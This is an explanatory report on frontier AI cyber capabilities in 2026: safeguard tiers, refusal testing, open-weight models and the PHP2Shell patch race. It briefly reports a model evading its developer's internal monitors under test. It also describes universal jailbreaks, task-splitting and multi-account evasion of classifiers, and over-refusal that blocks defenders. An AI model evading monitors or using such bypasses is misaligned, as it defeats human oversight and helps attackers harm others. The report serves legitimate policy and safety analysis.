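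Astra also has a monitor for harmful actions that no user requested. It reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task, but it runs while the model works, so damage can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors in tests where researchers pushed it to do so.

### When a defender and an attacker ask for the same thing

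Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a web server and asks whether a crash could let an outsider run commands. The server's maintainer needs the answer to decide how urgently to fix the crash, and a thief needs it to break in. The model usually can't check whether the user has permission to attack the target, which is the difference between the two.

According to OpenAI, security experts who advise the company suggested judging requests partly by where the work takes place. They thought much vulnerability research should stay available if it concerns the user's own software, open-source programs or a test lab, and leads to something defensive, such as a patch. That would spare many honest researchers from refusals, but it wouldn't stop attackers. Many servers run open-source software, so a criminal can do all the research on a private copy before attacking someone else's machine.

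Attackers can also hide their purpose by dividing up the work. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign split its intrusions into small tasks for Claude, and a task such as listing the services on a machine is routine for administrators. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can also spread the tasks across several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's classifiers are supposed to stop users without trusted access from running large automated searches for flaws or chaining exploits.

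### What counts as too capable

OpenAI decides how strict the safeguards must be by rating each model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches one of them, "High", if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

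OpenAI classifies a model as "Critical" if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits, of every severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even while only OpenAI staff can use it.

Google DeepMind had one cyber threshold as of January 2026. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The April update to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added lower thresholds for some other dangers but not for cyber. Google's wording is closer to what people fear but harder to test. A benchmark can show that a model exploited a browser, but not how much more damage criminals will do as a result.

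Anthropic no longer has a threshold for cyberattacks, so its policy names no level of hacking ability at which the company has to add safeguards. In January the Forum still listed a threshold for Anthropic models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could commit sabotage from a trusted position, and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Yet hacking ability drove more of the changes in the company's latest risk assessment than anything else, according to an outside analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic clearly takes the danger seriously, since it kept Mythos Preview from the public.

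### How OpenAI released a Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company could no longer rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

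OpenAI paused certain training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. It held back larger runs for future versions for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model two days later.

The evidence for the rating is better than it seemed from the first announcement. According to the system card, the experts who led the browser and operating-system tests supervised only to keep the tests safe and check the results, and could not give the model ideas or steer its research.

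OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. In Astra's case, an internal advisory group made a recommendation and the company's leaders made the decision. They relied on a report that the public can read only in summary. They may well have been right, but their company wanted to sell the product they were judging.

### Who gets the stronger version

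OpenAI's access programme for defenders is called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber. At launch only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals have to verify their identity and turn on extra account protection.

The tier makes a big difference to what the model will do. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be used in an attack, while Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission against themselves, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some restrictions remain with Daybreak Blue, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests.

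Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* questions whether this restriction was necessary, since OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to everyone and AISI had found the two models about equally good at hacking. According to the article, critics suspect that Anthropic limited access because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

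That may have played a part, but ExploitBench showed that Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, so the restriction did keep the public from a level of skill that GPT-5.5 didn't offer. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had separate access tiers for their most cyber-capable configurations.

Vetting also has weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fake credentials, people change jobs, and legitimate organisations have dishonest employees. A thief who takes over an approved account also gets access to the stronger model, so OpenAI requires the extra account protection.

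### What testers found

To measure refusals, OpenAI had AI attackers write prompts to get past its models, then ran them on each model with the classifiers switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cyber prompts and Astra refused 91.5%. The gap is far too big to be chance, but the real improvement is probably smaller, because the attackers wrote their prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly.

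Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so it is less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. Cyber was still its weakest category. By comparison, it refused 97% to 98% of the prompts about biological weapons.

Human experts have bypassed safeguards on earlier models. AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final set worked because of a configuration error in the version OpenAI provided.

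OpenAI searched much harder for weaknesses in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym using the best universal jailbreak OpenAI found. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% without the jailbreak, so bypassing the refusals barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks using the same jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

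This is good evidence that classifiers can stop jailbreaks the developer knows about, but unknown ones remain a problem. In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, AISI found new universal jailbreaks, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find more.

Unlike a criminal, AISI's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the model that enforced them, and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened. An outsider would probably need much longer than six hours to find a jailbreak. But criminals can share or sell a jailbreak, so only one of them has to find it.

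For Astra, four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find some that got help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them. Its account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no cyber round by AISI. Given the institute's record against the two previous models, that is the result it would be most useful to have. (The Zero Energy tests don't fill the gap, because they ran with the safeguards off.)

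### What persistence does

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of attempts get through, and an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt succeeds with probability s, whatever happened before, then:

**chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, ten independent attempts give about a 59% chance of at least one success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, where the chance per attempt is 41%, two attempts give about 65%.

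Real attempts aren't independent, though. The same 8.5% of prompts might work every time while the others never do. Repeating a failed prompt would then be pointless, but someone with a large and varied collection of prompts would soon find one that works. Attackers also learn from refusals and adjust. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that change their approach during a conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

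The formula does not hold for a universal jailbreak, because the chance of success is low until somebody finds one, then close to 100% until the developer blocks it. How long a jailbreak takes to find and how long the developer takes to notice it are therefore better measures of protection than a refusal rate.

The 59% figure also leaves out the classifiers. If they caught 80% of the harmful answers that got past the model's training, the chance of success would fall to 1.7% per attempt and about 16% over ten attempts. This again assumes independence, but a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model's training may also get past the classifiers.

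Account monitoring helps because failed attempts leave a record. Suppose, for illustration, that each failure carries a 20% risk of a ban. The chance of getting past the model within ten attempts then drops from 59% to about 30%, since most attackers lose their account first. But an attacker with three accounts has a 66% chance. Bans are therefore less effective when new accounts are easy to open, which is another argument for checking identities.

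Monitoring can also catch an attacker later, because a real intrusion takes many requests and each one gives the classifiers another chance to detect the misuse. Anthropic detected the espionage group that used Claude, but only after the group had broken into several organisations.

### What the safeguards cost defenders

Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to tell dangerous flaws from harmless ones, and standard Astra almost never writes one. OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. Trusted access solves much of this for large companies, but the Frontier Model Forum worries that smaller organisations will struggle to pass the vetting.

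Honest users far outnumber attackers, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags honest people. If 100,000 people used a model for security work and 100 of them were criminals, a monitor that caught 80% of the criminals and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 80 criminals and 999 honest users. Banning every flagged account would shut out far more honest users than criminals, which is a good reason for OpenAI's milder steps, such as closer monitoring or an invitation to apply for trusted access.

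An honest defender who is refused may also have no approved alternative, while a criminal can switch to another model, as the users of ARTEX did with cheap Chinese ones, and lose only the difference in quality. That difference is probably small for scanning a network, so refusing hurts defenders and does little to stop criminals. It is still large for building new exploits against hardened software, so restrictions there are easier to justify.

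### What the law requires

Company policies like these became a basis for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Anthropic addresses these duties in a separate document, so the missing cyber threshold in its main policy doesn't exempt it from them.

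SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal directs step by step may therefore fall outside that definition.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice explains how to do this and lists cyber offence among the risks that developers must consider. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine these developers from August 2026.

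Government testing in the United States has depended on agreements with the companies. In August, OpenAI said that government agencies would test Astra, and listed this among the steps it was taking under its own framework. According to OpenAI, Britain's AISI got access to unreleased versions of the company's safeguards through a collaboration with it.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets a level of hacking ability at which a company must hold a model back. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready in time. Its current policy no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google also allows itself to treat a rival's similar, poorly protected model as a reason to accept more risk from its own. This reasoning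 makes sense for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

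## What changes when a model's weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of its safeguards stop working and nobody can take the model back. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Closed models are those that people can use only through services the developer controls. In December AISI reported that an open-weight Chinese model had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. No open-weight model has yet matched GPT-6 Astra in AISI's tests.

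### A file that nobody can recall

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion of them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Running the model is harder than storing it, because the weights alone would fill the memory of about four A100 chips, but people can rent them by the hour.

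Most of the layers that protect a model like Astra depend on every request passing through the developer's computers. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the developer can't see the requests, close the account or block a jailbreak discovered later. It also can't withdraw the model, because people can keep copying it. A government order restricting who may use a model can work only if the developer controls who logs in, as it does with a closed model. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos.

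A downloaded model still has the refusals it learned in training, but they are stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Often the model refuses little to begin with. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

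Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and the failure of simple techniques against Claude is weak evidence of how it would hold up against a skilled tester. The finding about GLM-5.3 is still believable, because SaferAI and AISI had similar experiences with other open-weight models.

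A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that anyone could misuse. AISI tested this on open-weight biology models in October and found that it worked, but that the effect might not last if someone trains the model further. It would probably be harder for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

Licences do little to prevent misuse, because ransomware gangs, unlike companies that fear lawsuits, will ignore the terms. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Its competitor Moonshot AI wrote a custom licence for its Kimi K3 model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

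### Measuring the lag

Testers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the closed model with about the same score and counting the months between the two release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, did this for GLM-5.2 and for V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest require at least ten years' experience. The models also had ten runs at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

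| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This estimate slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was already seven months old and hadn't been the best at hacking even when it was new. However, AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated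 them slightly.

The same run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, so an attacker could buy roughly 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and no open-weight model had finished The Last Ones by then.

Other groups' estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. It put the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, so by this measure GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI found the opposite pattern. It estimated in May that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in general ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.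 So there is no clear evidence that open-weight models gain hacking ability either sooner or later than other skills.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July, shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it "significantly below" the newest American models, which they tested with safeguards off. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The score gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

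On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps with the same token budget, so by this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. The gap with the newest models was large mainly because those models had improved so much since February.

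Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the company's own results, reported by Baptista and Chen for Reuters, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The two are effectively tied, but CyberGym no longer separates the best models well. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. If Z.ai tested under similar conditions to the two institutes, the best open-weight score rose from 24% to 54% between the June and August releases.

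Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios were harder for GLM-5.3. It completed three of 13 at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's February model completed none of Irregular's scenarios, and its June model completed seven of 11. GLM-5.3 appears to fall between the two, although the sets of scenarios differ in size.

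A test on real software is more worrying. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. The work used about $1,000 of computing. As with exploit_agent, starting from a fix is easier than finding a zero-day. The result is still far beyond what Kimi K3 managed on ExploitBench three months earlier, although the browser and set-up were different.

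### When an open-weight model might match Astra

The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so it lagged Mythos 5 by four months for people using Moonshot's service and by five for anyone who wanted to run the model unobserved.

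AISI used new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, but still without human defenders. Martin reports that on the easiest, a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, and the model refused nothing. "Comparable" is a loose description with so few successes, because two in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

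If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. They would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, between March and June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

These dates are a projection from only a few models. In July AISI warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a successor to Mythos Preview, which suggests that open-weight models did repeat those jumps quickly. But Astra then made another jump. It took over Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every completed run, while neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 got through it. AISI's warning now applies to whether open-weight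 models will repeat Astra's jump. Developers of open-weight models could also start keeping their best models closed, which would lengthen the lag even if they didn't fall behind in skill.

### Copied skills, stolen weights and borrowed accounts

Capability can also spread without anyone else getting access to the original model's weights. In distillation, a developer sends a leading model many requests, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains some of the original's capability at much lower cost.

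The White House and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling models without permission. The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

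The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. American models' safeguards block most answers that contain exploits, so a developer who trains on those models' answers would collect few examples. If so, the safeguards slow rival developers as well as criminals.

A simpler explanation is that building exploits was new and hard for all models. GPT-5.5 didn't manage to run its own code by exploiting any flaw in the main ExploitBench test either. The protection also looks temporary, because exploits can be checked automatically, so a developer can let its model practise without a teacher model. Z.ai included practice on cyber tasks in GLM-5.3's training, and GLM-5.3's reported ExploitBench score was far above Kimi K3's.

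A thief who copied a closed model's weights would get the whole model with no lag. This is one reason it matters that OpenAI's rules require safeguards on a Critical model even while only OpenAI's staff can use it. A spy agency that stole a model would probably want to keep it to itself, so theft might give the model to one government rather than to every criminal, though others could get it if somebody leaked it or stole it again. EternalBlue, the exploit used in WannaCry, became public after thieves took it from the National Security Agency.

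Stolen or resold accounts also give immediate access to a leading model, but the requests still pass through the developer's safeguards, and the developer can close the account. Attackers may be able to collect such accounts in bulk, because software like LiteLLM, which criminals compromised twice in 2026, handles access keys for many AI companies.

### The argument over publishing

Open-weight models can help defenders. In July, Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in on its systems after guardrails stopped American models from helping, according to Axios.

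Defenders can also run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending private source code or records of a break-in to another company. It costs less, and no provider can change or retire it while they depend on it. Outsiders can also check claims about it. Anyone with the hardware can repeat a test on GLM-5.3, whereas only organisations with access from Anthropic could test Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise Z.ai's safeguards, agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

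The argument against publishing weights is that vetted access to closed models can provide many of the same benefits without arming criminals. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills. OpenAI sells the closed alternative, but the argument is reasonable for large companies, which can usually pass the vetting. It is weaker for small organisations that can't, and for foreign ones after an order like the one on Mythos, because they may have no strong model to use except an open-weight one.

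The effect of releasing a model's weights depends largely on what attackers can already download. A second model at GLM-5.3's level would give them little they don't already have, so withholding it would mostly hurt defenders. The first open-weight model that could take over a network like Zero Energy would give them a lot, and its developer couldn't undo the release if it turned out badly. The case for at least delaying its release is strong, even for people who generally favour openness.

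### What a delay is worth

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. It acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release. Since users can remove the safeguards, the more lasting benefit would have to come from flaws that the partners found and got repaired. Two weeks is very little time for that, compared with the 90 days usually allowed for repairs.

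Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview lasted longer. Fasano and colleagues say it gave defenders a head start, during which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and that models with similar abilities have now reached the public. Attackers could still use GLM-5.3 to find any of these vulnerabilities that maintainers haven't repaired.

Suppose a closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an equally good open-weight model arrives six months later. If maintainers fix 150 flaws a month and users install the fixes, 100 remain when the open-weight model arrives. If maintainers fix only 30 a month, 820 remain. Doubling the delay to a year would still leave 640 at the slower rate, so faster repairs would protect people much better than a longer delay.

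## Can defenders fix flaws before attackers use them?

Defenders often have a fix ready before most attackers learn of a flaw, but the fix can take weeks or months to reach most machines. AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit the flaw during that delay. The largest test so far came in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Attackers tried to exploit them millions of times within a day of the fix's release, but few attempts are known to have succeeded. The flaws were hard to exploit, and large hosting companies had received the fix in advance, but defenders can't count on either next time.

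### The race from discovery to repair

A repair goes through five steps, and attackers can catch up at any of them.

| Step | What defenders do | What attackers can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher finds the flaw | Find the same flaw independently |
| Report | The researcher tells the maintainers privately | Steal the report or pick up a rumour |
| Fix written | The maintainers choose a repair and test it | Use the flaw as a zero-day if they know of it |
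| Fix released | The maintainers publish a new version | Compare it with the old version to locate the flaw |
| Fix installed | Users update their machines | Attack machines that still lack the fix |

A flaw is hard to keep secret once the fix is out, because the fix shows where the flaw was. An attacker who compares the old and new versions may find that only a few lines differ. If the new version checks the length of a file name, the old one probably didn't, and the attacker can test that guess on an unpatched copy. Comparing versions used to take skilled work, but software like exploit_agent now does it automatically. Open-source projects can also reveal a flaw before users can install the fix, as Mozilla did with the Firefox fixes that GLM-5.3 turned into attacks.

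In July 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, a program that runs hundreds of millions of websites, less than two days after the fix came out. The flaw let an outsider run code on a site without logging in. The security company Searchlight Cyber had found it with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in a search that took about ten hours and $25 of computing. Working demonstrations of the attack were circulating within hours of the fix.

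### How many machines are still exposed

Suppose half of the machines that still lack a fix install it every h days. Then, t days after the release:

**share of machines without the fix = 2^(−t/h)**

If h is 20 days, 97% of machines are exposed when an exploit arrives after one day, and 35% when it arrives after 30 days. The table compares these figures with those for faster installation and for a case where half of the machines never get the fix.

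| How users install the fix | Exposed after 1 day | Exposed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining machines every 20 days | 97% | 35% |
| Half of the remaining machines every 5 days | 87% | 2% |
| As in the first row, but half of all machines never install it | 98% | 68% |

Installing fixes four times as fast helps a lot if attackers need a month to build an exploit, but not much if they need a day. Even then, it helps after the first day, because attackers can't reach every machine at once. To protect people from an exploit built in a day, maintainers have to get the fix to many of them before releasing it publicly. The plan for PHP was for hosting companies to install the fix in advance. If companies that run 60% of the machines do this, only about 39% of machines are exposed after one day.

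### PHP2Shell

In 2024 a PHP developer noticed a mistake in how the language manages memory. Somebody suggested a way to exploit it, but nobody got it to work, and clearer problems took priority. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the repair then stalled for months. One possible fix would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to knock servers offline, and a third required changes to thousands of add-ons by other developers. PHP's small security team decided by consensus and feared choosing badly.

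The memory flaw was first discovered without AI, but AI tools helped turn it from a theoretical worry into an emergency. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), on 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported the memory flaw and a second one in PHP's error handling, after researchers had used services from Anthropic and OpenAI to scan PHP. Calif had exploits that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI and two other security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits. Since four organisations found the same flaws within months, attackers with similar tools could probably find them too.

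The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, publicly released the fix 71 days after Calif's report. It gave the fix in advance to large hosting companies and to distributors, which package PHP for other users, and asked them to keep it secret until 22 October.

The secret started to leak on 20 October, when the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared on forums at about 15:00 UTC with an exaggerated severity score but no technical details. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, and said it couldn't release sooner because distributors were still packaging the fix. Five hours later Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies spread even though it deleted the original. Early the next morning the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix, so attackers could study the fix before most users could install it.

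Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified releasing the fix early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up, and the Foundation had found no working exploit among those in circulation. Tsai (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell* that Amazon later found an attempted exploit from 17 October in the records of its decoy servers. Somebody apparently knew about the flaws before any of the leaks, which partly supports Lorenc's argument. But the early release protected only Chainguard's customers, and it gave every attacker a copy of the fix.

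The official PHP fixes came out at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, many of them as a precaution, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the sites affected. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed.

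Attackers moved faster, and Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. But Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said it had expected attackers to move much faster. A researcher at the security company Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day, but most attackers may have been sending code that didn't work on the servers they targeted.

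A few attacks did succeed. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that by 29 October the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six. Another company, Dream, described a more serious campaign against firewalls that ran PHP. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet and narrowed the list to 240 that suited their exploit. They broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October, and used a separate Linux flaw to gain full control. They only left a back door on 22 of them. The other two appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation, and there the attackers also collected passwords and private keys.

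Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group because of the language, hacking tools and AI models the attackers used. The models are weak evidence, since anyone can use DeepSeek or Kimi. Dream also found that someone had installed Claude Code, but this doesn't show how much any of these tools contributed.

By 30 October the mass attacks that many experts expected had not happened. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both the advance distribution of the fix, which he thinks worked despite the leaks, and luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the response had been an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this, because sites that went offline or updated quickly were no longer targets, and on 21 October their operators couldn't have known how long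 attackers would need. Some shutdowns were probably unnecessary, but for a bank a few hours offline is much less damaging than losing control of a server.

### How many AI-found flaws get repaired

By KIberblick's count, Anthropic had reported to maintainers about 13% of the entries on its public list of open-source flaws by November. Even if maintainers had fixed all of these, most of the list would remain. Many of the other entries are unchecked and may not be real flaws, so the share of real flaws fixed could be higher than the share of entries fixed.

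Smaller efforts do much better. The repair rate was about 80% both for KIberblick's own reports and for the planted flaws that systems found in DARPA's 2025 final. Mozilla, which has paid security staff, fixed hundreds of flaws in a single Firefox release. DARPA's result is the least realistic, because the systems didn't have to persuade anyone to accept a repair. PHP's developers had several possible repairs for the memory flaw and still took two years to ship one. The common factor in the successes seems to be a manageable number of credible reports that go to people with time to act on them.

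The UK government tried to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers could use them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions over a month in which staff from nine government organisations scanned publicly available government code with frontier models. They recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. They fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

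One critical weakness was in an automated workflow that supported a major government service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the workflow would run part of the comment as a command. The usual protection against unknown contributors covered proposed changes but not comments on them. An attacker could have stolen access tokens this way and might then have altered the service's code.

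Staff already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place, and the centre gives no overall repair rate for the less serious ones. The centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it. One team ran each project through six stages in which AI agents checked one another's conclusions, and a person then verified the results. Another used conventional scanners to produce leads for a model to investigate. Agents still produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, and each confirmed flaw then had to go through the normal repair process.

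### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Even the best search for flaws can miss some. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program can't break a stated rule. Testing every value of a four-byte input takes about 4.3 billion tests, while a proof can cover them all by reasoning about the code. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so if an AI model writes a faulty one, the checker rejects it.

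Writing such proofs used to be slow. The proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

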